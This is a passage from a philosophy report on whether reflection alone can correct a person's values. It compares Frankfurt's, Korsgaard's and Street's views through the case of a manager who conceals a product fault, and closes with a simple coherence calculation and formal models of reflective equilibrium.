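The stipulation fits badly with Frankfurt's list of corrections, because the list is most useful to people who waver. Divided Mara's unease about her customers gives her a motive to look at the complaints file and think again. Wholehearted Mara lacks that motive, and Frankfurt goes further, saying that a wholehearted lover *cannot* bring herself to take steps that would make her love fade. She may want to understand the firm better, because a lover wants to serve what she loves, but this gives her a motive only to look for better ways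 to protect it, not to ask whether she should.

In *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, Davenport distinguishes several ways a person could endanger something she cares about. She could deliberately act against it, or pursue a line of questioning that she knows might undermine it. She could also do something for another purpose while expecting it to weaken the care as a side effect. On Davenport's interpretation, the strongest volitional necessities rule out deliberate opposition and knowingly risky questioning, but not the side effect.

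If that is right, Wholehearted Mara cannot seriously examine her devotion to the firm once she sees that doing so might threaten it, but she could still change by accident. She might read the complaints file to estimate the cost of lawsuits and find, after forty letters, that the burns have begun to bother her. She would then have the kind of conflict that Frankfurt's method can address. It is harder to say that the letters corrected her, because before reading them she accepted no standard by which her indifference was a mistake.

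### Endorsement without end

If a desire becomes Mara's own only when she endorses it, we can ask what makes the endorsement her own. A third-order desire might, but then we can ask the same question about that desire. Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, and said that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no room for further questions. Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton with respect to her second-order desires, having them without caring which prevailed. He thought it arbitrary to call a commitment decisive if this just meant refusing to let the series continue.

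Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer Watson, one of which compares identification to checking a sum. If someone has added up a column of figures, found no conflict between her results and has no reason to expect one, she can stop without being arbitrary, although she could always check again. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), stopping need not be dogmatic, since she can decide that no more checking is warranted while accepting that she may later have reason to revise her answer.

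In 1992 Frankfurt added the idea of satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which a person has no tendency to change her condition. Because satisfaction is the absence of such a tendency rather than a further attitude, it does not seem to need endorsement itself. Peeters accepts that this stops the regress of endorsements, but thinks satisfaction is too weak to be what makes someone a person and conflicts with Frankfurt's view of persons as active.

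*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) defends Frankfurt by making caring more basic than deciding. On this proposal, a person's decision to side with a desire is genuine and effective only if she already cares about something in the relevant way, but her caring does not depend on any such decision. This fits the 2004 lectures, where the series of questions ends with what a person cannot help loving.

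These replies probably stop the regress, but the comparison with arithmetic shows what they leave unexplained. When several additions agree, this is evidence that the total is right, because there is a correct total and careless errors would probably have produced different results. Frankfurt denies that a person's final ends have anything similar to match once she knows the relevant facts about herself and what she loves. If Mara finds no conflict in her will, she has learned that her values are settled, but this is not evidence that they are the right ones.

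### Implanted devotion

Suppose someone alters Divided Mara's brain while she sleeps, removing her concern for the customers and all her reservations about the firm. She wakes up as Wholehearted Mara, entirely happy with her values.

Frankfurt would accept that her new devotion has full authority for her. In the 2004 lectures, he says that what counts is a person's current effort to define and manage herself, not how she came to be as she is. According to Davenport, Frankfurt insisted in 1975 that higher-order volitions keep their authority even if someone implants them directly, a view Davenport calls highly counterintuitive. Frankfurt's 1971 paper includes a milder case, in which someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict. He concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug.

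There are good reasons to hold this position. Nobody chooses the upbringing that gives them their first values, and Mara's father may have shaped Mara's values for his own convenience. If outside causes were enough to disqualify a value, few values would be left. *Carving a Life from Legacy*, which draws on a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, similarly argues that if people like us can have free will at all, it must be possible to act freely without having had control over the character we act from.

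Scanlon also gives little weight to origins. If a neuroscientist made a man feel a moment's hatred for certain people, we would learn nothing interesting about him. But Scanlon thinks that if she changed him so that he was angry whenever he saw them from then on, he would have become a worse person, just as if the change had happened naturally.

However, these arguments concern whether an attitude belongs to a person, or whether she is free or open to criticism when she has it. They don't show that the operation corrected Mara's values. Scanlon judges the content of the man's attitudes, so he can say that the man has become worse. Frankfurt can say that Mara now harms things he loves and that her earlier self would have been appalled, but he can't say that she has got anything wrong. Her wholeheartedness would be the same whether she had reached it through years of honest thought or through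 surgery, so it can't show that the change was an improvement.

Frankfurt compares his position to that of Descartes, who could rely on what seemed clearest to him only after arguing that God would not have made him so defective as to be misled by it. Frankfurt recommends a similar confidence in what we cannot help caring about, but he has nothing like God to guarantee it. If Mara found out about the operation, Frankfurt would presumably want to know how she reacted. If she was grateful for it, there would be nothing to correct, but if it horrified her, she would no longer be wholehearted and would have a conflict to resolve.

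### The wholehearted fanatic

One objection is that a fanatic who wants to destroy a neighbouring people might know all the relevant facts, understand himself perfectly and have no reservations. Frankfurt does not answer this directly in the lectures, but it is fairly clear how he would reply.

If a fanatic loves death or suffering for its own sake, Frankfurt would call him volitionally irrational, meaning that he is willing to do things no rational person could bring himself to do. Frankfurt says the same about David Hume's imagined character who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Such a person's will is "deformed", but he has not overlooked or miscalculated anything, and Frankfurt thinks we cannot reason with him about his ends. So even this fanatic would not discover an error by reflecting.

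Most fanatics are easier to understand, because they kill for something that other people also love, such as a homeland or a faith. Frankfurt's corrections would apply to many of them, since they may believe lies about their victims or use the cause to hide a private resentment from themselves. If a fanatic passes these checks, Frankfurt can offer only separation or a fight. We still do not have to tolerate him. Frankfurt explains moral blame as a kind of anger at someone who deliberately injures an ideal we love, and we can be angry with the fanatic and try to stop him even if he is as wholehearted as we are.

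*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* suggests that critics who complain that Frankfurt's account lacks normative foundations often miss his aim, which is to explain how people can avoid being passive in how they care about things. This is a reasonable defence of his work on free will, since a fanatic can be an active and responsible agent. It is a less convincing defence of the 2004 lectures, where Frankfurt calls wholehearted love "the only legitimate authority" on which our normative convictions can finally rely. If he is right, the fanatic's love has the same authority for the fanatic as ours has for us.

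Wholehearted Mara is not volitionally irrational in the way that Hume's character is. She does not want anyone to suffer for its own sake, and people hide dangerous faults often enough to show that her choice is not unthinkable for human beings. Frankfurt regards morality as working out how people should live together, given the basic ends that none of them can help having, such as avoiding serious injury. But Mara can want to avoid being burned without caring whether anyone else is. She may even agree that hiding the fault is immoral. Frankfurt holds that this would not settle how important it is for her to obey morality, and she would have to decide that by asking what she loves.

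If she understands herself and the firm correctly, then on Frankfurt's view she has nothing left to correct. Her customers could return their heaters or sue her, but while the fault stays hidden they don't know they have any reason to do either.

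## Korsgaard on testing motives against one's identity

On Frankfurt's view, a person who fully understands herself and what she loves has nothing left to correct. Korsgaard also traces reasons to the people who have them, but she thinks that anyone who treats something as a reason has committed herself to more than she may have noticed. If she is right, Wholehearted Mara could find out by reflection alone that she ought to care about her customers.

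### The test

When a person notices a desire, she gets some distance from it and can ask whether it is really a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks no other animal faces this question. The person cannot answer it by pointing to the desire's strength, and Korsgaard also rejects the answer that the desire's object is valuable in itself. On Korsgaard's view, calling a desire a reason means saying that it survives scrutiny.

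Suppose another complaint arrives, and Divided Mara has an impulse to file the letter unread. She steps back and states the impulse as what Kant called a maxim, which includes an act and its purpose: "I will leave this letter unread so that I don't have to know how bad the burns are." She then asks whether someone with her identity could will that maxim as a law. If so, the impulse is a reason. If not, she has to reject it, and her rejection obliges her not to file the letter for that purpose.

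The test concerns how an act and its purpose fit together. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, I may keep my own weapon because I want it, and I may refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. But I may not refuse to return yours because I want it, even though that act and that purpose are each acceptable in other combinations.

A practical identity, in Korsgaard's sense, is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing. Mara's left-handedness is not a practical identity unless she values herself as a left-handed person. Most people have a jumble of these identities. Mara is a daughter, a manager and a granddaughter, and each identity gives her reasons to act and rules some actions out. A person's strictest obligations come from the identities she cares about most, because if she violated those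 obligations, she could no longer think of herself in the way that makes her life seem worth living.

People often fail to do what they have concluded they should, and then they feel guilty. In Korsgaard's terms, reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. If Divided Mara thinks of herself as an honest manager and sees that her maxim does not fit, she has found a mistake by a standard she accepts, even if she leaves the letter unread.

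### The lawyer and the second will

The test can also count against decent feelings. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will among his papers that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could easily suppress this will and is tempted to do so.

The lawyer would disapprove of herself for doing this, but she accepts Hume's explanation of that disapproval. Hume says people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts tend to bring down the system of justice, and they still disapprove when a particular act does no harm. The lawyer's act would stay secret, damage nothing and pay for research, so she decides that her disapproval is poorly grounded here and sets it aside or tries to resist it. Hume could point out that she may still hate herself afterwards.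 Korsgaard replies that this is the wrong kind of defence. The feeling might be strong enough to stop the lawyer, but she would cure herself of it if she could, so it does not give her what she regards as a reason.

The lawyer may now decide to do whatever is most useful, but Korsgaard sees no reason for the lawyer to stop there. Her attraction to usefulness is one more inclination, and since she does not believe that usefulness is a reason in itself, she can question this inclination just as she questioned her disapproval. Hume asked, on reflection, whether our moral feelings in general are good for us to have. Korsgaard concludes that people have to ask this about each motive as it comes up, and that morality consists in doing so.

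If Hume's explanation is true of the lawyer, her change of mind looks like a correction, since she presumably thought all along that she should not follow a feeling whose basis is missing. But she may disapprove of suppressing the will because her client trusted her. Then the basis of her feeling is still there, and she has used a bad theory to talk herself out of it. Reflection can destroy a value in this way, by misdescribing it, and the person may not notice. Divided Mara, for example, could put her unease about the customers down to her grandmother's scolding, when in fact she minds that people are getting burned.

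### Why the test leaves the content open

Korsgaard separates two principles that Kant did not. In her usage, the categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims they can will as laws. The moral law also requires that every rational being be able to accept the maxim as part of a workable scheme of cooperation.

Korsgaard argues that the categorical imperative applies to anyone with a free will. A free will needs some principle, because otherwise it would choose for no reason. But it would not be free if it took that principle from outside, so its own nature requires only that the principle be a law. She concedes that this does not establish the moral law, because it does not settle whom the law has to cover.

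That depends on how the person thinks of herself. Someone who thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist, and someone who thinks of herself first as a member of a family or a nation will follow a law for that group. Only someone who thinks of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings has the moral law as her own. Wholehearted Mara thinks of herself as the steward of the firm. She can will that anyone in her position should hide a fault to save the firm, so her maxim passes. She may even accept that her valve supplier has reason to hide its faults from her, and she will inspect its valves more carefully.

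Korsgaard admits this leaves an "element of relativism". She describes a knight who says he will be dishonoured unless he fights a duel with a man who insulted him. We think it is wrong to try to kill someone for hurting your feelings. But the knight's identity is his reputation in a small social world, and he may be right that he would lose that identity by refusing. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that we could use what we know about human nature to rank such self-conceptions by how well people flourish under them. This ranking would help an outsider compare the knight's values with ours, but it would move Wholehearted Mara only if she cared about flourishing.

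Even if the moral law applies to everyone, it leaves many choices open. In *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, Carlsmith asks how a person could choose between identities that are all morally permissible. He imagines a young atheist who reads a passage from Matthew and wonders whether to become a Christian. The atheist can tell from his present identities what he values, but he is asking what he *should* value. More information may not settle the question. Carlsmith also imagines a businessman who wonders whether to take up a social worker's values. The businessman already knows more about poverty than she does, but he doesn't know how to value the facts. Wholehearted Mara is in much the same position, since she has read the whole complaints file, but she isn't wondering whether to change her values.

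### From particular identities to humanity

Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reflects far enough will find that they have an identity they cannot give up. She introduces the idea using the example of communitarians, who criticise liberals for neglecting people's ties to particular communities. A communitarian may argue that human beings need such ties and that their lives are meaningless without them. In arguing this, he is no longer speaking just as a member of his own community, because he is treating it as important that human beings in general get what they need.

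Her main argument takes the same path. "Humanity" here means the capacity to reflect on one's impulses and choose one's ends for reasons.

1. A human being is reflective, so she can act only on what she takes to be a reason.
2. She takes an impulse to be a reason only by endorsing it from the standpoint of some practical identity.
3. So she cannot act at all unless some practical identity has authority for her.
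4. Her need for such an identity does not come from any of her particular identities. It comes from her humanity.
5. So if she treats any particular identity as a source of reasons, she must also value her humanity. **(This is the disputed step.)**
6. So if she has any reasons at all, she must value her own humanity.

The 1996 book version adds that a person can shed her particular identities but not her need to have some (quoted at length in Moland 2008, *Commitments of a Divided Self*). Mara could leave the firm and become a nurse, but she would still need some idea of who she is.

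The conclusion is only about the value of one's *own* humanity. Korsgaard accepts that consistency requires Mara to admit only that a customer's humanity gives the customer reasons, just as hers gives her reasons. But Mara already thinks that the company that makes the valves has its own reasons. To show that the customers' reasons are also reasons for Mara, Korsgaard adds a separate argument that reasons cannot be private.

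The usual objection to the disputed step is that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. Painkillers are valuable to someone only when she is in pain, but she does not value the pain. Similarly, Mara may need a practical identity because she is a reflective animal and still regard her reflectiveness as a plain fact about her, or even a nuisance. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, calls this a major difficulty.

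In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) argues from what it is to value a person, rather than from her earlier general claim that a condition of all value must itself have value. We normally show that we value people by treating the things they choose, or have an interest in, as worth pursuing. If I pursue something only because it is in my interest, I am treating myself in the same way, so I already value myself. Korsgaard once thought the argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but she now thinks it shows that people presuppose their own value whenever they value anything else.

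The new argument is better, and it works well for ordinary wants. If Mara buys lunch because she is hungry, she treats her own hunger as mattering. The argument works less well for love. Wholehearted Mara pursues the firm's good for the firm's sake, and if asked why it mattered, she would talk about the firm, not herself. Korsgaard could reply that if nothing has value independently of us, the firm matters only because people care about it, so Mara must be treating her own caring as enough to make a thing worth pursuing. This reply has some force against an anti-realist. But Mara could accept that her ends come from her love and still deny that she herself has any particular worth. She might, for example, be willing to ruin her health for the firm.

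### Cohen's Mafioso

In a commentary published with Korsgaard's book, G. A. Cohen described an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso does not believe in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping promises just because they are promises. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he makes himself do it, because he could not live with himself if he didn't. He has stepped back from an impulse, tested it against who he is and rejected it. If that is enough to create an obligation, he seems to be obliged to do the hideous thing.

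Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, because he endorses the code, but that he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If her other arguments succeed, this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and he would have to give up being a Mafioso.

This reply is no stronger than the argument to humanity. If the disputed step fails, the Mafioso can ask himself why honour matters, answer that it just does, and be no worse off than anyone else whose justifications come to an end. Telling people to keep reflecting is reasonable if they stopped because they were afraid of the answer, as Divided Mara did, but the Mafioso may have stopped without any such fear.

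Even if the argument succeeds, it may leave the Mafioso with a conflict. Korsgaard says in a footnote to the lectures that moral laws do not abolish the laws that come from narrower identities and do not always override them. So even if he saw that he ought to leave the Mafia, he might still have some obligation to carry out his last job.

Korsgaard's defenders disagree about how much to concede to Cohen. *Deep Reflection* concedes very little. It defends the orthodox Kantian claim that immorality is always irrational, and argues that Cohen makes too much of the difference between Korsgaard and Kant on where moral norms come from. On this reading, critics overlook how much immoral action results from inadequate reflection. The Mafioso would then be like someone who accepts a set of axioms but hasn't worked out a theorem that follows from them.

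Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, concedes more. He borrows from Williams the example of a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. A Kantian would normally say that this man has reasons to be nicer and is irrational to ignore them. Velleman thinks the man may have no such reasons, given the sort of man he is, but that it is irrational to be that sort of man. Presumably he has some reason to stay married, yet he treats his wife in a way that would suit a stranger or an enemy, so he is committed to projects that conflict. His reasons may favour each unkind act, but he is irrational to have reasons that he cannot cope with together. Velleman believes that Korsgaard's replies to her critics already imply a view of this kind. *Deep Reflection* objects that he confuses her theory of agency with his own.

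Velleman's view seems true of many people who behave badly, and it fits Divided Mara, who is trying to be both loyal to the firm and decent to its customers. But it doesn't help with someone whose projects fit together. Wholehearted Mara has no conflict for Velleman to point to unless the argument to humanity gives her a second commitment.

In *The Mafioso Case*, Bagnoli (2009) argues that an immoralist like the Mafioso is not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection requires relating to others as equals. She thinks reason can only show him a change that it would make sense for him to make, not that he would be incoherent to refuse it. This claim is more modest than Korsgaard's and more believable, but the Mafioso can ask why only reflection among equals counts as proper, and it is hard to answer him without appealing to morality. Bagnoli (2021) goes further and argues that if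 endorsement is something a person rehearses in her own imagination, it leaves out the power of practical reasoning to transform people.

### Street's denial that agency has moral content

Sharon Street, whose own constructivism starts from whatever values a person happens to have, objected more generally in 2012 that nothing moral follows from the standpoint of agency as such. Korsgaard claims that if you are an agent, you must value your humanity. Street argues that if "must" means every agent has a reason to do so, whatever she already values, then Korsgaard has assumed the kind of independent normative truth she set out to do without. Or the claim may only spell out what an agent is, just as "to be a parent, you must have children" spells out what a parent is without giving anyone a reason to have children. On that reading, a creature that took nothing to be a reason would not be violating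 a requirement of agency, because it would not be an agent.

In David Enoch's better-known objection, someone agrees that agents must value their humanity but asks why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is like an agent but does not value his humanity. Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons arise from the standpoint of people who already value things, so she does not ask for a reason to be an agent. She denies only that this standpoint has any moral content built into it.

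A Kantian can reply that Street has missed a third meaning of "must". Street accepts that a person who has an end ought to take the necessary means to it. Some means, such as staying alive, are necessary for pursuing any end. So every agent has reason, from their own point of view, to secure those means whatever else they want, and this reason does not rest on an independent normative truth.

The reply may well show that some reasons apply to all agents, but those reasons are not moral ones. Wholehearted Mara has reason to look after her own life and her ability to act, since she cannot run the firm without them. This does not give her a reason to value those things for their own sake or to protect a customer's ability to act.

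### Korsgaard and Frankfurt

Korsgaard remarks in a footnote that the affinity between her account and Frankfurt's will be obvious, but she also disagrees there with his view of the wanton, who acts on his desires without ever taking sides among them. She thinks an animal can be like this but a person cannot. A person who always does what he most feels like doing is still reflective, so he must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason. That commits him to a principle, and she counts this commitment as a second-order volition. On her view, he has therefore taken a stand without noticing. Her argument for the value of humanity requires everyone to have taken some stand already.

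Korsgaard returned to Frankfurt in *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006), a comment published with his lectures. As the title suggests, they disagree about whether caring about something has a logic of its own that bears on morality. Frankfurt thinks that how much morality matters to a person depends on what that person cares about. In a review of the book, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Blumenthal-Barby (2010) objects that Korsgaard misunderstands Frankfurt's concept of the will and how he relates it to the self.

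Korsgaard's and Frankfurt's lectures show how easily the two philosophers could talk past each other on this. Korsgaard says that when a person deliberates, it is as if there were something over and above all her desires, something that is *her* and that chooses among them. For Frankfurt, a love the person did not choose is already part of her will.

Moland uses Frankfurt's account of love against Korsgaard. Her main example, taken from Williams, is a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams objected that if the man first looks for an impartial principle that permits him to save her, he has had "one thought too many". Korsgaard can say that he needs no such principle, because being a husband is part of his practical identity. Moland answers that Korsgaard traces every obligation to the threat of losing oneself, and that a man who saves his wife to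 avoid losing himself is hardly more appealing than one who consults a principle. Korsgaard could probably reply that the threat explains why he is obligated, but that he need not be thinking about it when he saves her.

Moland also raises a harder objection, that Korsgaard cannot explain how people take up commitments or give them up. If the self that reflects stands apart from all its commitments, it seems to have no basis for choosing. Korsgaard denies that she is describing a separate entity and says she is describing only how things seem to a person who is deliberating. But we can still ask on what basis that person deliberates, which is close to the question that Carlsmith's young atheist could not answer. Carlsmith suggests that Korsgaard should weaken her claim that it is up to us which of our identities we treat as sources of reasons, which would bring her view closer to Frankfurt's.

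For Frankfurt, Wholehearted Mara can discover by reflecting what she cannot bring herself to do. She might picture the fault burning a child she knows and find that she could not keep quiet about that, even for the firm. She would then learn that she is less single-minded than she thought. If she finds no such limit, she can learn nothing more about her ends from Frankfurt's account.

On Korsgaard's view, Mara might feel no sympathy for her customers, even a hidden one, and still have to admit that their burns count, much as a person can find that her beliefs imply something she has never believed. This would correct her by a standard she had relied on all along, but it requires both the disputed step and the argument that reasons cannot be private. If only the disputed step holds, Mara learns that she was wrong to treat herself as a mere instrument of the firm. She may start going home earlier,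 but she has no new reason to tell her customers about the fault. If neither holds, she can still test whether she is living up to her identity as the firm's steward, and she may conclude that she should hide the fault more carefully.

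## Where coherent reflection stops

Street's own constructivism has no counterpart to Korsgaard's argument to humanity. On this view, a person has only her existing values to work from, and each must withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the others. How far reflection can correct her therefore depends on what that scrutiny involves.

### Withstanding scrutiny

Street calls her theory Humean constructivism, after Hume, who denied that people can work out what to want by reason alone. It starts from what she calls the practical point of view, which belongs to anyone who takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional, or reasons for other things. Street tries to describe what valuing involves without assuming that anything in particular is worth valuing. On this theory, a person's reasons are just those that follow from her own practical point of view.

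People can still be wrong about their reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes Street's example of someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but does not realise that she can do so only by plane. Given her own judgement, she has a reason to take a plane, even though she does not know it. Similarly, if Wholehearted Mara judges that she must keep the firm alive, and only a recall would do that, she has a reason to order one even if she thinks silence is safer.

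Suppose someone insists that she must get to Rome, knows that only a plane will get her there, and says she has no reason at all to take one. Street thinks this person has not really judged that she must get to Rome, so she is not making two judgments that clash. In Street's view, a certain amount of coherence is part of what it is to make a judgment.

Most conflicts are less blatant. A seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), discusses Street's case of a woman, here named Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the judgment that is more deeply Beth's should take priority, and that depth depends on how strongly she holds the judgment and how central it is among all her judgments about reasons.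 Her wish to live and nearly everything else she cares about support each other, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

The handout objects that this rule does not follow from what valuing is. Street replies that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that Beth is, in an important sense, identified with her strongest and most central values. But someone could understand what it is to value something and still deny that a person's reasons depend on her identity in this way. The handout raises a similar doubt about the Rome case. If I judge that *you* must get to Rome, then by my lights you have a reason to board a plane, but it plainly doesn't follow that you have one. So something more than the concept of judgment must explain why a person's own judgments settle what she has reason to do.

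These objections seem right, and the one about depth matters in practice. Divided Mara's loyalty to the firm has shaped her working days for twenty years, while her concern for the customers bothers her mainly at night. On Street's rule, the loyalty probably takes priority. Mara might reasonably wonder whether a value should take priority because she has built so much around it, especially if she did so to avoid thinking about the other value.

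### The coherent Caligula

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He has made no mistake about ordinary facts, none of his values conflict, and he has no deeper commitment by which he could condemn what he does. His judgment appears to be true on Street's theory.

Street accepts this. She calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" and argues that they seem mistaken mainly because we have not properly imagined them. One of her examples is a woman with anorexia who values a trim figure above everything else, including her life. In a real case, we would expect her to have false beliefs about her body or other values that the illness was overriding. Street says that we might tell the woman "Go for it" if long conversations had ruled all of this out.

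It is harder to say this to Caligula, because he harms other people. People who call him mistaken may partly mean that somebody should stop him, and Street can agree with that. His victims, and anyone who cares about them, have reasons from their own points of view to resist him. But Street has to deny that Caligula has any reason to stop.

This is a larger concession than an expressivist has to make. An expressivist customer can say that Wholehearted Mara ought to have warned him, however stable her devotion to the firm. On Street's theory, his claim that she had a reason to warn him is false. Street avoids the special immunity from error that Egan found in Blackburn's account, but only by extending it to everyone who is coherent enough.

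She can add that coherent Caligulas are at best extremely rare. Guardo quotes her as saying that similarities in people's reasons depend on "contingent similarities" in their starting points and circumstances, and on a shared human nature. Most actual tyrants want affection or a good name as well as power, so they have something to lose by their own standards. This is reassuring about Caligula but less so about Wholehearted Mara, who needs no strange desires and just has to care about nobody but her own people.

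Street has claimed that constructivism itself is one conclusion about reasons that does follow from every point of view. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If selection had nothing to do with independent normative truths, our values would match them only by luck. If selection led us to those truths, the realist must rely on a scientific hypothesis that does worse than a simpler one, that certain values just helped our ancestors reproduce. Guardo replies that this argument relies on standards of good reasoning, and that Street is a constructivist about those standards too. He imagines a believer called Shannon, who holds that she should not draw a conclusion if doing so would make her severely depressed. The argument may give Shannon no reason to abandon realism. Guardo thinks actual realists do share Street's standards, so the argument can still give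 them such a reason. But if he is right, coherence alone does not commit everyone even to the same way of reflecting.

### Judgments that cancel out

Caligula is a problem for Street because his judgments fit together too well. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* presents the opposite problem, in which a person's judgments conflict. Suppose you judge that you ought to have lunch, and the café has soup and salad. You judge that, all things considered, you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup, while knowing that you can't have both. You are deeply confused and endorse both judgments at once, rather than dithering between them.

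On Street's theory, such a direct conflict means that you have made neither judgment, so neither can give you a reason. Depth does not settle the conflict, because you hold both judgments weakly and little depends on either. You can see that both dishes are cheap and filling, but you do not take that to be a reason for choosing either. You therefore seem to have no reason to have either the soup or the salad. But it is more natural to say that you have some reason to have each, and that both of your judgments were too strong.

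Street's principle about Rome cannot recover these reasons from your earlier judgment that you ought to have lunch, because it covers only *necessary* means, and neither dish is necessary. A principle covering *sufficient* means would give you a reason for each dish, but also a reason to kill yourself, since that too would end your hunger. Its defenders say that this reason exists but is so weak that it sounds absurd to mention it. That reply is awkward for Street because most people firmly judge that they have no such reason at all, and she would have to let a very slight implied judgment override a deep one.

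Street could add an exception for means that a person judges she has no reason to take. But if the exception is principled, it should also apply to necessary means, and then the woman who must get to Rome could lose her reason to go there because she sees no reason to get on a plane. Nor can Street treat the confused diner as one more eccentric and say "Go for it", since the eccentric is satisfied with her values, while the diner needs help deciding.

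The lunch case is probably rare, as its inventor admits, though Street says that a theory of value has to handle hypothetical cases. It also depends on the diner having no further judgments to fall back on, whereas divided Mara has some. Even if she judges both that she ought to hide the fault and that she ought to disclose it, she also judges that the firm's survival matters and that burns are bad. These two further judgments don't contradict each other, and they give her some reason on each side. But there may be no fact about which side wins. If her loyalty and her concern are equally deep, Street's theory gives her reasons but no verdict, and further reflection would not uncover one.

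### Stuck below her own best

Examining values one at a time sometimes keeps a person from reaching a set of values that is better by her own standards. The calculation below is this report's own illustration and does not come from the literature.

Suppose Mara has three commitments: the firm comes first, secrecy is acceptable, and her customers' harm is not her concern. Give each a value *x* of +1 if she holds it and −1 if she has dropped it. Her overall fit is

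Fit = (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − c(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The first bracket measures coherence. Each pair adds 1 if Mara holds both commitments or neither, and subtracts 1 if she holds only one, since a person who stops accepting secrecy but still thinks that only the firm matters is inconsistent. The letter *c* stands for the weight of her concern for her customers, which counts against all three commitments.

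| Commitments dropped | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| One | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Two | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| All three | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

With *c* at 0.5, Mara has a mild concern for her customers. She asks herself whether secrecy is acceptable. It seems fine to her because she also believes that the firm comes first and that the burns are not her business. Dropping this commitment alone would lower her score from 1.5 to −1.5, and she gets the same result when she questions either of the others. Dropping any two would also give her a lower score than she has now. But dropping all three would raise her score to 4.5, the highest she can reach. She would no longer put the firm above everything or accept secrecy, and she would treat the burns as her business. These attitudes fit together as well as her old ones did.

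This change would be a correction in a fairly strong sense, because Mara would count it as an improvement by the same standard before and after. But she won't get there by small steps. If she dropped one commitment by accident, say after blurting out the fault to a friend and feeling relieved, the single change that would most improve her fit would be to readopt it. The first step would be an improvement by itself only if she cared much more about her customers.

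With *c* at 0, holding all three commitments and dropping all three score the same. Mara could move from one to the other, but the change would not be an improvement. A *c* of −0.5 describes someone who sees sympathy for customers as a weakness to resist. Wholehearted Mara might be such a person, and if she is, her present view is the best one for her.

In every column, dropping one commitment from the full set makes things worse. So if Mara tests her commitments one at a time, she gets the same result whichever column she is in, and she can't tell whether she has reached her best view, has reached one of two equally good views, or is stuck with one view when a better one exists.

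She can find out on her own. Three commitments allow only eight combinations, which she could in principle go through in an evening, but thirty would allow more than a billion.

The arithmetic is crude, since it weighs every pair equally and puts coherence and concern on one scale, but it shows that "withstanding scrutiny" is ambiguous. Mara's acceptance of secrecy withstands scrutiny when she judges it by her other two commitments, but not when she compares whole sets of commitments. Street's rule about depth does not obviously settle which test should count, because it ranks judgments within the point of view a person already has.

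### Simulated reflection

Some philosophers have studied this kind of process with computer models. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman and John Rawls made popular, in which a person repeatedly adjusts her particular judgments and some general principles to each other until they fit.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a small stock of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. An agent has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same stock. They score each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the agent's initial commitments C₀, as follows:

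Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

A is "account", or how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. S is "systematicity", which rises when more follows from fewer principles. F is "faithfulness", or how much of her initial view the agent has kept. The weights α sum to 1. The agent picks the best-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. No step lowers the score, and the process always ends.

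In one of their examples, the agent starts with a contradiction and removes it by dropping the commitment that fitted worst with the others. In another, which is closer to Divided Mara's situation, the agent starts with five particular judgments that are consistent but don't support each other. One principle implies the first three judgments and rules out the fourth. A rival principle implies the last three and rules out the second. The two principles contradict each other, and the agent has equally good grounds for adopting either. The model has two best endpoints, one for each principle, and a random choice between tied options decides which one the agent reaches. Either way, she rejects a judgment that she accepted at the start and would have kept if the other option had been chosen.

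Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 randomly chosen sets of initial commitments, and it found a best-scoring state 95 per cent of the time. In 500 more runs, with their example cases and randomly varied weights, it did so 88 per cent of the time. Of these successes, 75 per cent in the first batch and 65 per cent in the second were full equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly what the agent is committed to.

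These agents can replace all their commitments in one step, which few people could do. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the original model with versions in which the agent changes her attitude to only one sentence per step. The comparison covers 576,000 set-ups with different logical relations, initial commitments, weights and ways of scoring deviations. When the agent could search widely, 73 to 76 per cent of the distinct endpoints were best-scoring states, compared with 33 to 45 per cent when she changed one sentence at a time (chapter "Global Optima and Fixed Points"). Agents limited to one change at a time did worse as the number of sentences grew.

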